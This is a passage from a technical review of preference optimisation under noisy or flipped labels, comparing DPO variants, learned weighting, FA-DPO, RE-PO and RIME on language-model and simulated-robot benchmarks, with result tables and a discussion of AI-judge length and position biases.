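When flipped labels reduce a 90% preference for A over B to 74%, labels favoring A need 3.2 times the weight of labels favoring B to restore the original gap. Unlike a symmetric loss, these weights would recover the scale of the gap as well as the order of A and B.

Finding them would normally take clean labels. Qu and colleagues use consistency instead:

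1. The network sees a pair's score gap and the sum of its two scores, and gives the pair a weight between 0 and 1.
2. The language model takes a trial training step with these weights.
3. A translation program turns prompts into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning.
4. Where the model is at least 60% sure of its preference on the original prompt, the weight network learns to make the model's preference on the reworded prompt match.
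5. The language model takes the real training step with the new weights.

The proof that ideal weights recover the clean solution assumes clean labels in step 4, so it doesn't apply to the consistency test. A model that always ranks the longer reply higher would pass that test perfectly.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one pass over Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-5.1 compared each method's outputs with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts. Every method in the table won more often than it lost. Ties were common, so a method could beat DPO with a win rate below 50%.

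| Win rate against DPO (Qu and colleagues) | Unbiased loss | Dr. DPO | Fixed weight $p$ | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% flips | 45.4% | 55.4% | 55.0% | 61.6% |
| Summaries, 30% flips | 53.6% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 61.1% |
| Summaries, 40% flips | 52.4% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 61.1% |
| Dialogue, 20% flips | 44.5% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Dialogue, 30% flips | 49.9% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 74.0% |
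| Dialogue, 40% flips | 41.4% | 39.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |

The fourth column shows the results of multiplying each pair's DPO loss by $p$. The gradient weight becomes $p(1-p)$, so this is equivalent to using the sigmoid loss. The results were within 3.3 points of Dr. DPO's in every row, as the mathematics suggests. Smoothing and IPO did worse than plain DPO throughout.

The learned weights did best in four of the six rows, with large gains in two. But their results depend on the 60% confidence threshold in step 4. On summaries with 20% flips, a threshold of 55% lowered the win rate from 61.6% to 54.6%, and 70% lowered it to 50.9%, below the fixed weight's win rate. Training the network on clean labels instead of consistency gave similar results overall, but worse results at 20% flips on both tasks.

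The network learned to recognise some flipped labels. When 20% of the summary pairs had flipped labels, it gave untouched pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33, which cut the flipped pairs' share of the total weight from 20% to about 10%. When 40% of the dialogue pairs had flipped labels, the weights barely differed, averaging 0.52 for untouched pairs and 0.50 for flipped ones.

### Pairs that stay in the data but stop counting

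A developer can rescale all the weights by changing the step size, so the important quantity is a contradicted label's weight relative to an undecided pair's. The table sets the weight at $p=0.5$ to 1 for every method.

| Probability $p$ of the recorded label | DPO | Sigmoid, or Dr. DPO at $\beta'=1$ | Dr. DPO at $\beta'=0.5$ | Hölder-DPO at $\gamma=2$ | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0 |
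| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 |

The ramp loss acts as a filter because it gives no weight to labels with $p$ below about 0.27 or above 0.73. Hölder-DPO and Dr. DPO with a small $\beta'$ effectively filter out strongly contradicted labels, and the sigmoid loss nearly does so once $p$ falls to 0.01. DPO-PRO never drops a pair for contradicting the model, though it erases narrow preferences. The learned weights of Qu and colleagues only partly filter out flipped pairs, which kept an average weight of at least 0.33.

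As with the mixture loss, a down-weighted pair regains weight if training on other pairs raises its $p$, but an error in the model that no other data contradict will persist.

More careful weighting can't fully solve this. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for every pair during training, and treats a reliability of 0 as a reversed label. When 10% to 30% of labels were flipped, its win rate didn't fall as flips increased, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels. But the paper also proves that finding every flip from one label per pair requires score gaps between outputs that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. At a gap of $\Delta$, roughly a share $e^{-\Delta}$ of honest labels favour the worse output. Among 10,000 pairs with a gap of 3, almost 500 honest labels would do so, and they would look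 exactly like flips. The gap would have to exceed about 9 for the expected number to drop below one, and few real comparisons are that clear.

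## Errors that depend on what is being compared

Most corrections so far assume that an error is equally likely on every pair, but real errors cluster on particular kinds of pair. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits a labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the annotator and the circumstances of the moment. A uniform flip rate covers only the circumstances, and RE-PO's reliability scores cover habits that affect every pair alike, so neither can represent an annotator who judges short answers well and long ones badly.

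### Where people and AI judges go wrong

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that answers with many factual claims, advanced code or mathematics are hard for both people and AI judges to evaluate. Someone who can't follow the code may judge by style, and someone comparing two long lists of facts can overlook the one false statement. When people compared legal answers for *JudgmentBench* (2026), length was associated with about 66% of their advantage over guessing. This doesn't prove bias, because longer legal answers are often better since they cover more edge cases. However, an annotator could do fairly well on these pairs by looking only at length.

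AI judges supply the labels for many data sets, including UltraFeedback. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) had an AI judge relabel a large set of human comparisons between chatbot replies, and the new labels matched the old ones on only 68% of pairs. Part of that gap comes from near ties, but AI judges also have systematic biases. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges saw each pair in both orders. When rating overall quality, they chose whichever answer came first in both orders 16.4% of the time, and whichever came second 5.4% of the time. This position bias varies widely between models and data sets, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, position bias acts much like random label flips.

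Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for long answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a comparison a tie but the judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. According to research reviewed in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), AI judges may also favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them.

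Such a bias can make a judge wrong on most pairs of one kind while its overall accuracy looks acceptable. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges on answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. If the two accuracies were 65% and 52%, the judges would have been right on about 88% of pairs where the more informative answer was correct, but only about 16% of pairs where it was wrong.

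### When more data teaches the wrong order

The flip rate $\varepsilon(x)$ can vary with the pair $x$. As with uniform flips, the better output's lead in the labels is its true lead multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon(x)$. If $\varepsilon(x)$ exceeds one half, this factor is negative, and most recorded labels favour the worse output.

Suppose annotators flip 5% of the labels on 800 ordinary pairs and 60% on 200 pairs that compare a short correct answer with a long mistaken one. The overall flip rate is 16%, about the rate implied by the agreement between InstructGPT's labelers. If 90% of people truly prefer the short correct answer, it receives only 42% of the labels. The majority of 11 labels would favour it 29% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels only 5%. Collecting more labels of this kind therefore increases the model's confidence in the wrong order.

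Correcting for the average flip rate doesn't help. With $\varepsilon=0.16$, the mixture loss lowers the correct answer's share from 42% to 38%. On the ordinary pairs, where 86% of labels favour the better output, the same correction overshoots the true 90% and pushes the model to certainty.

Content-dependent errors can also go undetected by any method that looks for labels that disagree with the model's predictions. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes labels that are flipped exactly where a second rule disagrees with the true preference. For example, the longer answer might be less accurate in 30% of pairs, with annotators always choosing the longer one. Every label then fits the rule "longer is better", so a model can learn that rule and its predictions will match every label, including the wrong ones.

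The same paper simulated comparisons in which the model had to recover the direction of increasing quality in a space of numerical features. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, DPO's estimate was off by about 22 degrees on average. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality, it was off by 34 degrees. Robust DPO, which corrects for the overall flip rate, left this error unchanged, and the best method reduced it only to 32 degrees. Training on correct labels gave an error of 9 degrees.

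### How FA-DPO predicts a flip

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu and colleagues propose flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO, which estimates $\varepsilon(x)$ from the pair itself. The loss is the mixture likelihood with a separate flip rate for every pair, which a logistic model predicts:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\sigma\big(\omega\cdot h(x)+\omega_0\big).$$

The list $h(x)$ holds six numbers, which are the average and the absolute difference, across the two outputs, of three quantities:

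- **Length**, because long replies are tiring to compare.
- **Log-probability under the language model**, as a measure of perplexity, because unusual text may be hard to read. As written, the formula uses the total over all tokens and not the average, so this feature also tracks length.
- **DPO score**, because a small difference (the reward margin) suggests a close call.

The weights $\omega$ and the constant $\omega_0$ are learned. If $\omega_0$ were $-3$ and each 200 words of average length added 1, the predicted flip rate would be 8% for 100-word replies and 62% for 700-word replies.

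Training alternates between the two models:

1. The language model trains with ordinary DPO for a warm-up period.
2. With the language model fixed, the flip model updates. A label with $p$ below one half raises the predicted flip rate for pairs with similar features, and a label with $p$ above one half lowers it.
3. With the flip model fixed, the language model updates on the mixture loss, using the predicted flip rates. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

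Xu and colleagues say this takes about as much compute as DPO, because training already produces the log-probabilities and scores, and the whole procedure makes a single pass over the data.

All six features stay the same whichever reply the annotator chooses. FA-DPO can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes on long replies, but it can't learn that they favour the longer of two replies. If annotators always pick the longer reply and it's better half the time, the best prediction from length alone is a flip rate of 50%. FA-DPO would then ignore these pairs instead of correcting their labels.

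### When the push changes direction

The gradient weight is that of the mixture loss, with the predicted $\varepsilon(x)$ in place of a single flip rate:

| Probability $p$ of the recorded label | $\varepsilon(x)=0.1$ | $\varepsilon(x)=0.3$ | $\varepsilon(x)=0.5$ | $\varepsilon(x)=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.07 |

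At a predicted flip rate of 50%, the label carries no information and the weight is zero. Above 50%, the factor $1-2\varepsilon(x)$ makes the weight negative, so training moves the model towards the response that was labelled worse. FA-DPO does this for kinds of pairs that people usually label wrongly, whereas RE-PO does it for annotators who are usually wrong.

As with Crowd-BT's reversed rankings, the labels on such pairs aren't enough to show that they are reversed. A receives 26% of the labels if 90% of people prefer it and 80% of labels are flipped, but also if 10% prefer it and 20% are flipped. To distinguish these cases, the language model has to generalize from other, correctly labelled pairs.

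Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the same solution as clean data if the flip rates are known and none equals one half. They also prove that the flip model converges to the right weights if the language model already gives the true preference probabilities and none of these is too close to one half. Each theorem assumes that the other model is already correct, so neither shows that the alternating procedure finds the right solution for both the language model and the flip model.

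### Six methods with up to 40% of labels flipped

In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and Golden HH. For the runs with added label flips, they first removed UltraFeedback pairs with close scores. They then built a random flip model using the kinds of features described above, adjusted it until the desired share of pairs had a flip probability of at least 0.8, and reversed the labels of only those pairs.

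Each cell gives the share of clean test pairs ranked correctly, followed by the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| UltraFeedback (Xu and colleagues) | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 / 67.0 | 61.8 / 60.1 | 58.6 / 56.4 | 55.4 / 64.7 | 51.9 / 64.4 |
| SimPO | 63.6 / 62.6 | 63.7 / 51.2 | 57.8 / 56.5 | 55.5 / 54.9 | 51.8 / 55.8 |
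| ROPO | 70.8 / 66.8 | 64.9 / 66.9 | 58.9 / 65.6 | 55.2 / 64.4 | 54.1 / 67.3 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 / 66.7 | 62.6 / 67.8 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 56.7 / 66.6 | 53.9 / 67.1 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 / 65.6 | 65.9 / 56.7 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 56.9 / 57.9 | 47.7 / 57.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 / 66.9 | 67.2 / 68.5 | 69.8 / 66.9 | 71.0 / 69.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |

| Golden HH (Xu and colleagues) | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
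|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 / 87.0 | 93.5 / 34.1 | 83.5 / 30.0 | 73.3 / 21.1 | 58.6 / 26.9 |
| SimPO | 98.3 / 65.1 | 93.6 / 30.0 | 82.8 / 24.9 | 73.3 / 22.4 | 60.9 / 27.5 |
| ROPO | 98.8 / 70.5 | 93.3 / 81.2 | 82.9 / 54.3 | 72.3 / 53.5 | 62.0 / 49.2 |
| Conservative DPO | 99.2 / 88.4 | 93.2 / 57.0 | 82.5 / 62.3 | 73.3 / 37.8 | 60.9 / 49.1 |
| Robust DPO | 96.8 / 77.3 | 96.7 / 82.8 | 87.8 / 53.6 | 73.7 / 58.1 | 56.8 / 54.1 |
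| FA-DPO | 99.6 / 88.7 | 99.2 / 88.9 | 98.1 / 82.9 | 99.0 / 87.7 | 98.8 / 78.6 |

DPO's accuracy on Golden HH closely tracks the share of flipped labels. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, a model that learned the right order for the untouched kinds of pair and the reverse order for the flipped kinds would score about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. DPO scored 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%. On UltraFeedback, where DPO scores 68.2% without flips, the same calculation gives 53.6% at 40% flips, and DPO scored 51.9%. A model with accuracy near chance has therefore probably learned opposite preferences for different kinds of pair, rather than nothing.

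ROPO and the two corrections that use a single flip rate mostly show the same decline. At 40% flips, robust DPO did worse than plain DPO on both data sets, which fits the earlier example where correcting for the average flip rate widened the wrong response's lead. FA-DPO stayed above 98% on Golden HH and around 70% on UltraFeedback.

The win rates are harder to interpret because they don't always track accuracy. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, DPO's accuracy drops to near chance, but its win rate is only 2.6 points below its starting value. On Golden HH with 10% of labels flipped, DPO still ranks 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its win rate falls from 87% to 34%, so it writes worse replies than the model it started from. Xu and colleagues suggest that methods like DPO overfit more when the preferred and rejected replies differ greatly in style, as they do in Golden HH.

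The judging instructions may also make some of the damage on UltraFeedback harder to see. They gave harmlessness the highest priority, while UltraFeedback's labels are mostly about helpfulness and truthfulness. FA-DPO's win rate on that data set was at most 3.3 points above the next best method's, which isn't much with 1,000 prompts. The lead was clearer with larger models judged by GPT-4o. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate was 68.5% with Llama-3.1-8B and 59.0% with Mistral-7B, compared with 56.1% and 35.4% for DPO.

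### How well the simulated flips suit FA-DPO

The added flips are close to a best case for FA-DPO because they come from a logistic model on the kinds of features that FA-DPO's own logistic model uses. To make the test less favourable, Xu and colleagues gave FA-DPO only the length features. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.935 with the true flip probabilities, so length alone was evidently enough to predict most of the pattern.

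The flips are also unusually regular, since every pair above the threshold has a reversed label and no pair below it does. Once FA-DPO has found the threshold, it can reverse the labels on one side and keep those on the other. Human annotators are unlikely to get every long pair wrong and every short pair right. The results show that knowing what the errors depend on helps a great deal, but they don't show that human errors depend on length, perplexity and reward margin.

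### Content-dependent errors in simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of errors on simulated robots. A script compared clips using the true reward, and they then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels in several ways:

- **Similarity:** pairs of clips that resemble each other, measured directly or after a neural network has compressed them.
- **Magnitude:** pairs that differ greatly in the forces at the robot's joints or, for robot arms, in how far the hand moves.
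- **Margin:** pairs to which the reward model currently gives the closest scores.
- **Hybrid:** pairs chosen by margin together with similarity or magnitude.
- **Adversarial:** pairs on which the reward model already comes closest to agreeing with the wrong label.

Every setting was run five times on three movement tasks (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and three robot-arm tasks. The main method tested was RIME, which drops or reverses labels with a high loss. On the movement tasks, RIME's average return was lower with content-dependent errors than with uniform flips in 65 of 96 combinations of task, error type and error rate. This count ranged from 11 of 32 combinations on Walker to 30 of 32 on HalfCheetah.

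Margin errors are hard for RIME because they fall on pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, which is the worst case for any filter based on the loss. The table shows average returns on HalfCheetah for RIME and two methods with no noise filter, PEBBLE and RUNE. RUNE encourages exploration where reward models disagree.

| HalfCheetah (Li and colleagues) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
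| RIME, uniform flips | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| RIME, margin errors | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| PEBBLE, margin errors | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |
| RUNE, margin errors | 654 | 613 | 413 | 211 |

With 40% margin errors, RIME learned almost nothing, while the methods that kept every label still made some progress. On other tasks, RIME often came out ahead:

| Returns with 30% of labels flipped (Li and colleagues) | Walker: RIME | Walker: PEBBLE | Quadruped: RIME | Quadruped: PEBBLE | Pressing a button: RIME | Pressing a button: PEBBLE |
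|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 535 | 313 | 130 | 2,782 | 259 |
| Similarity | 517 | 361 | 214 | 136 | 1,306 | 744 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 209 | 216 | 127 | 3,477 | 290 |
| Margin | 498 | 280 | 195 | 146 | 865 | 518 |
| Similarity and margin | 369 | 391 | 156 | 154 | 1,124 | 513 |

Li and colleagues conclude that methods with no denoising can outperform RIME in most settings. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But it was compared with three other methods (PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF), and if all four were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time. RIME did worse than that only on HalfCheetah.

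RIME also outperformed PEBBLE in most direct comparisons on content-dependent errors. It had the higher average return in 10 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah, 20 of 28 on Walker, 24 of 28 on Quadruped and 39 of 48 on the arm tasks. Individual differences are uncertain, since returns often varied by hundreds of points between runs. Overall, filtering still helps against many content-dependent errors, though it can fail completely against some. SURF often did worst on HalfCheetah, perhaps because it uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, which multiplies the errors the model has learned.

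Knowing the type of error again made a large difference. On Walker with similarity errors, Li and colleagues modified RIME to leave out the most similar pairs of clips, matching the share dropped to the true error rate, and this version consistently beat ordinary RIME. Keeping only the least similar half of the pairs, which doesn't require knowing the error rate, also helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong.

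### AI judges as teachers for robots

In a smaller test, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, replaced the script and compared pictures of a task. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and returns closer to zero are better. In the soccer task, a robot arm moves a ball into a goal, and higher returns are better. The table compares each judge with random flips at the same error rate.

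| Judge (Li and colleagues) | CartPole: errors | Return with judge | Return with random flips | Soccer: errors | Return with judge | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest judge got almost half of its CartPole comparisons wrong, but the cart still learned to balance the pole fairly well. Most of the judge's mistakes were on pictures with nearly equal pole angles, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. Learning failed when the same share of labels was flipped at random. At lower error rates, random flips did less harm than the judge's mistakes, so errors on similar pictures weren't always milder. In the soccer task, the robot didn't learn to succeed with any of the judges. In one picture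 the ball was already in the goal, but the judge described it as out of view. The larger judges had only one run each, so their results are weak evidence.

### Errors that nobody added

Experiments with added errors can't settle which method suits real data, because the researchers choose the pattern of errors. A better test would train on labels as annotators recorded them and evaluate the model on carefully relabelled pairs. Recent papers seldom do this. *PLC-DPO* and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, both from the second half of 2026, still flip labels at random in their noise tests on language models. Qu and colleagues corrected a small set by reversing labels that three AI judges all marked as wrong, but they used it to train their weighting network. The errors they added to the main data were still random. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward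 Alignment*, started from human labels on robot data but measured robustness by adding further errors. Their method was stable up to 20% added errors, and every method they tested got worse at 40%.

In Xu and colleagues' runs without added flips, FA-DPO used all six features and trained on the full UltraFeedback training set, errors included. It ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for DPO and 70.8% for ROPO, but its win rate was no better than DPO's. The test set excluded close pairs but kept its original labels, which came from the same source as the training labels, so rankings that reproduced a bias shared by both sets would be scored as correct.

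Automatic checks suggest that suspect labels are unevenly spread, both within and between data sets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model often disagreed with the labels in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, but less often with those on code, where a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to see. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues ran software called Cleanlab on five data sets. It flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, another set of human preferences. A label can also look suspect because it's hard to predict, so these figures aren't measured error rates.

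Correcting labels automatically has the same weakness. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods that use AI judges or reward models to decide which labels to remove or reverse. A judge that favours long answers would mark labels that correctly prefer short ones as mistakes. Pan and colleagues propose leaving out labels that conflict with those of similar texts. That works if errors are scattered, but if annotators get most long answers wrong, the similar texts have wrong labels too, and the method would drop the correct ones.

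Human labels can contradict the intended goal more often than they match it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human preference labels against the task's reward formula for a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the formula on 60% of pairs in one data set and 55% in the other. Guessing would give about 50%, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the 60%. The annotators may have misjudged the movements or cared about something the formula leaves out. In the second case, reversing their labels would be a mistake.

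## Whether separate warm-up and pretraining stages can be dropped

FA-DPO, which predicts a separate flip rate for every pair, starts with a period of ordinary DPO. Most of the other methods also begin with a model that has been through some earlier stage. These stages take computing time, often need data of their own, and can teach a model the very errors that a noise-tolerant loss is meant to keep out. "Warm-up" and "pretraining" can refer to any of four stages:

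- ordinary preference training before a method starts to judge labels
- unsupervised exploration, in which a simulated robot tries out movements before anyone compares clips
- training a reward model on other comparisons before the ones that matter
- supervised fine-tuning of a language model on example answers

A method can also drop a separate stage by moving that stage's training into its main loss, so the training still happens.

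### Judging labels before the model has learned anything

A method that judges labels by the model's predictions needs a model that is already partly right, but the model has to learn from those same labels. FA-DPO's loss shows the problem exactly. With a predicted flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability of a recorded label is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

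Before DPO starts, $p$ is 0.5 for every pair, so the last term is zero. A flip rate of 5% then fits the labels exactly as well as one of 45%, so the flip model gets no gradient. The language model likewise gets no gradient from a pair if the predicted flip rate is 50%. If the flip model started with all its weights at zero, it would predict 50% for every pair, and neither model's weights would ever change.

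A bad start can also make both models wrong. If the flip model's estimates begin well above 50%, the language model learns reversed preferences, and the two mistakes cancel in the formula. A warm-up with ordinary DPO avoids both problems by moving $p$ towards the pattern in most of the labels, so labels that break it stand out.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO with and without the warm-up on Golden HH, with 20% of labels flipped. They also varied how many batches of data each model trained on before training switched to the other.

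| Batches per turn (flip model, language model) | Accuracy without warm-up | Accuracy with warm-up | Win rate without warm-up | Win rate with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 85.0% | 98.6% | 57.4% | 70.0% |
| 20, 50 | 77.0% | 98.4% | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| 50, 50 | 83.2% | 96.8% | 76.9% | 82.9% |

Plain DPO, which ignores flips, was 83.5% accurate at this flip rate. FA-DPO without a warm-up therefore ranked pairs no better than DPO, and probably learned most of the flips as real preferences. Accuracy was lowest when the language model trained for longer than the flip model in each round, since it then learned more from the flip model's poor estimates. FA-DPO's win rates without a warm-up were still far above DPO's 30%, perhaps because even a badly estimated mixture loss limits overfitting.

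This warm-up takes little extra compute because it fits into the same single pass over the data. In these experiments, whether a label was flipped depended on the length of the replies, and DPO eventually learns such a pattern as if it were a preference. The warm-up has to end and the flip model take over before that happens, but a developer with real data can't easily tell when that is.

RE-PO, which estimates each annotator's reliability, needs no separate phase because it starts with a guess at that reliability. With a starting value of 0.9 and $p=0.5$, it gives every label a 90% chance of being correct, so the first updates are the same as label smoothing with a flip rate of 10%. These updates act as a warm-up with no end point to choose, since the estimates for individual labels diverge as the model learns.

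The starting guess for reliability matters because a value of exactly 0.5 would leave RE-PO stuck just like FA-DPO, but the guess doesn't have to be very good. In Cao and colleagues' tests, RE-PO still beat plain DPO when it started at 0.55, which makes the first update from each label only an eighth as strong as starting at 0.9 does. Those runs used models that had already learned to follow instructions, so they show that RE-PO can work without an estimator's warm-up but don't show whether it can work without fine-tuning.

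Label smoothing and the unbiased loss avoid the circular problem altogether because they only add a constant to DPO's gradient weight. The sigmoid loss, $1-p$, avoids most of it because it discounts labels that conflict with the model's predictions only as the model becomes confident.

### Exploration before the first comparison

Because comparing clips of an untrained robot teaches little, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, first rewarded the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations. If $s_t$ is the robot's state at time $t$, meaning the positions and speeds of its parts, the exploration reward is

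$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those the robot has already visited. The reward is high when even the nearby states are far away. After 10,000 steps of this, the robot moves in varied and fairly coherent ways, and the comparisons begin.

Lee and colleagues tested an initial exploration stage on a four-legged walking robot, using 1,400 comparisons from a script that made no errors. With exploration, the robot learned faster and ended up walking better. Adding the same stage to an older algorithm helped on two of three movement tasks. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 50 comparisons they made themselves, while Christiano and colleagues needed about 900 without this stage. Exploration doesn't explain the whole difference, because Lee and colleagues' method, PEBBLE, also reuses the robot's past experience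 and has a different way of choosing which clips to compare.

Robots can therefore learn without the exploration stage, at the price of more comparisons, and label noise raises that price further.

### RIME's warm start

After the exploration stage, PEBBLE keeps the robot's behaviour but resets the network that predicts future rewards and starts the reward model from random weights. Cheng and colleagues noticed that performance drops sharply at this point, especially with noisy labels. The new reward model has been trained on only a few labels, some of them wrong, and training on its scores makes the robot forget what it learned while exploring.

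RIME therefore trains the reward model during exploration too. It rescales the exploration reward to lie between −1 and 1 and minimises the squared error

$$\tfrac12\big(\hat r(s_t,a_t)-r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s_t)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's output and $a_t$ is the robot's action. The robot's behaviour, the reward model and the network for future rewards then all carry over. This adds some computation but no new stage, because the robot was exploring anyway.

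Cheng and colleagues tested the warm start and the label filter separately. Walker's results are total rewards and the button task's are success rates.

| Version | Walker, 10% flips | Walker, 30% flips | Button, 10% flips | Button, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Both (RIME) | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

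On Walker with 30% flips, the warm start alone added 52 points and the filter alone added 26, but together they added 310. With 10% flips, the filter without a warm start did worse than no filter at all. Walker results varied by 90 to 190 points between runs, so the small differences may be chance, but the gap between the last row and the others at 30% is much larger. The filter accounted for more of the gain on the button task, which had 20,000 comparisons at 30% flips, compared with 1,000 on Walker. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the warm start matters most when comparisons are scarce.

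The warm start's success is a little surprising, because the reward model has only learned to reward novelty and has no information about the task. On a walking task, a robot that moves around probably earns both novelty reward and task reward, so the model happens to start out roughly right. The two rewards are less closely linked when the task is pressing a button, which may be another reason the warm start helped less there.

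Losses that don't filter labels need no such start. One that Cheng and colleagues added to PEBBLE, called t-CE, keeps only the first few terms of the series

$$-\log p=(1-p)+\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}+\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}+\cdots$$

With four terms, the gradient weight is $(1-p)\big(1-(1-p)^4\big)$, about 0.18 at $p=0.05$, compared with 0.95 for the full logarithm. With 30% of labels flipped, this loss scored 548 on Walker, while RIME's filter without the warm start scored 457. On the button task it reached only 36%, but the simpler loss $1-p$ reached 71%, compared with 65% for the filter alone. Label smoothing did about as well as plain PEBBLE on both tasks. So the filter needed the warm start to clearly outperform losses that keep every pair.

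Pretraining the reward model doesn't make up for a filter designed to catch the wrong kind of error. Li and colleagues pretrained the reward model the same way in all their experiments, and RIME still learned almost nothing on HalfCheetah when 40% of labels were wrong on the closest comparisons.

### Learning from behaviour without rewards

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, published in June 2026, relies on pretraining much more heavily. The robot learns from recordings and can't collect new experience. Before using any preference labels, the method trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, on 5 million recorded steps without rewards. Together, the networks learn to predict which states the robot will reach later from each state and action. Roughly, the inner product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ gives the expected number of future visits to state $s'$, with later visits counting less, when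 the robot pursues the task described by the vector $z$.

Learning a new task then means finding the right $z$. If $b_w$ and $b_l$ are the averages of $B$ over the preferred and rejected clips, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z^\top b_w}}{e^{z^\top b_w}+e^{z^\top b_l}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $z^\top b$ as the score of a clip. While $B$ stays fixed, the method adjusts only the few hundred numbers in $z$, and the loss is convex, so optimisation can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A model this small also has less capacity to memorise wrong labels than a full reward network, which is a reason to expect it to be somewhat tolerant of them.

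The full method adjusts $F$ and $B$ along with $z$, which is less simple but works better. With 2,000 comparisons, it raised the average return over four tasks from 533 to 763 for Walker and from 663 to 847 for Quadruped. On Quadruped, the best of five methods without the pretraining averaged 631, and a version with the same pretraining but an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model averaged 714. The gain therefore probably comes partly from the pretraining and partly from how the method uses the labels.

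On Quadruped, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. Performance also fell gradually as the researchers corrupted more labels, and with 20% corrupted, the method still outperformed every other method in the comparison. Some corrupted labels became ties instead of reversals, so the test was milder than the 20% figure implies. If the two were equally likely, about 10% of all labels were reversed. The method's advantage shrank as corruption approached 50%.

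Pretraining took about 20 hours and fine-tuning about 10. All the tasks for one type of robot share the pretraining, so the time per task is lower than these figures suggest. The greater weakness is that the method depends on the recordings, because preference labels can't make up for behaviour that the data don't contain. In a maze with four rooms, the method scored 927 when the goal was in the top-left room, where most of the recorded movement took place. It scored 6 for the bottom-right room, which the recordings rarely reach, while another method scored 78.

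### Reward models that start from other comparisons

A similar stage exists for language models. Anthropic trained the reward models for its helpful and harmless assistant on other preference data before training them on the crowdworkers' comparisons. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls this stage preference model pretraining and places it between training to predict text and training on a small final data set.

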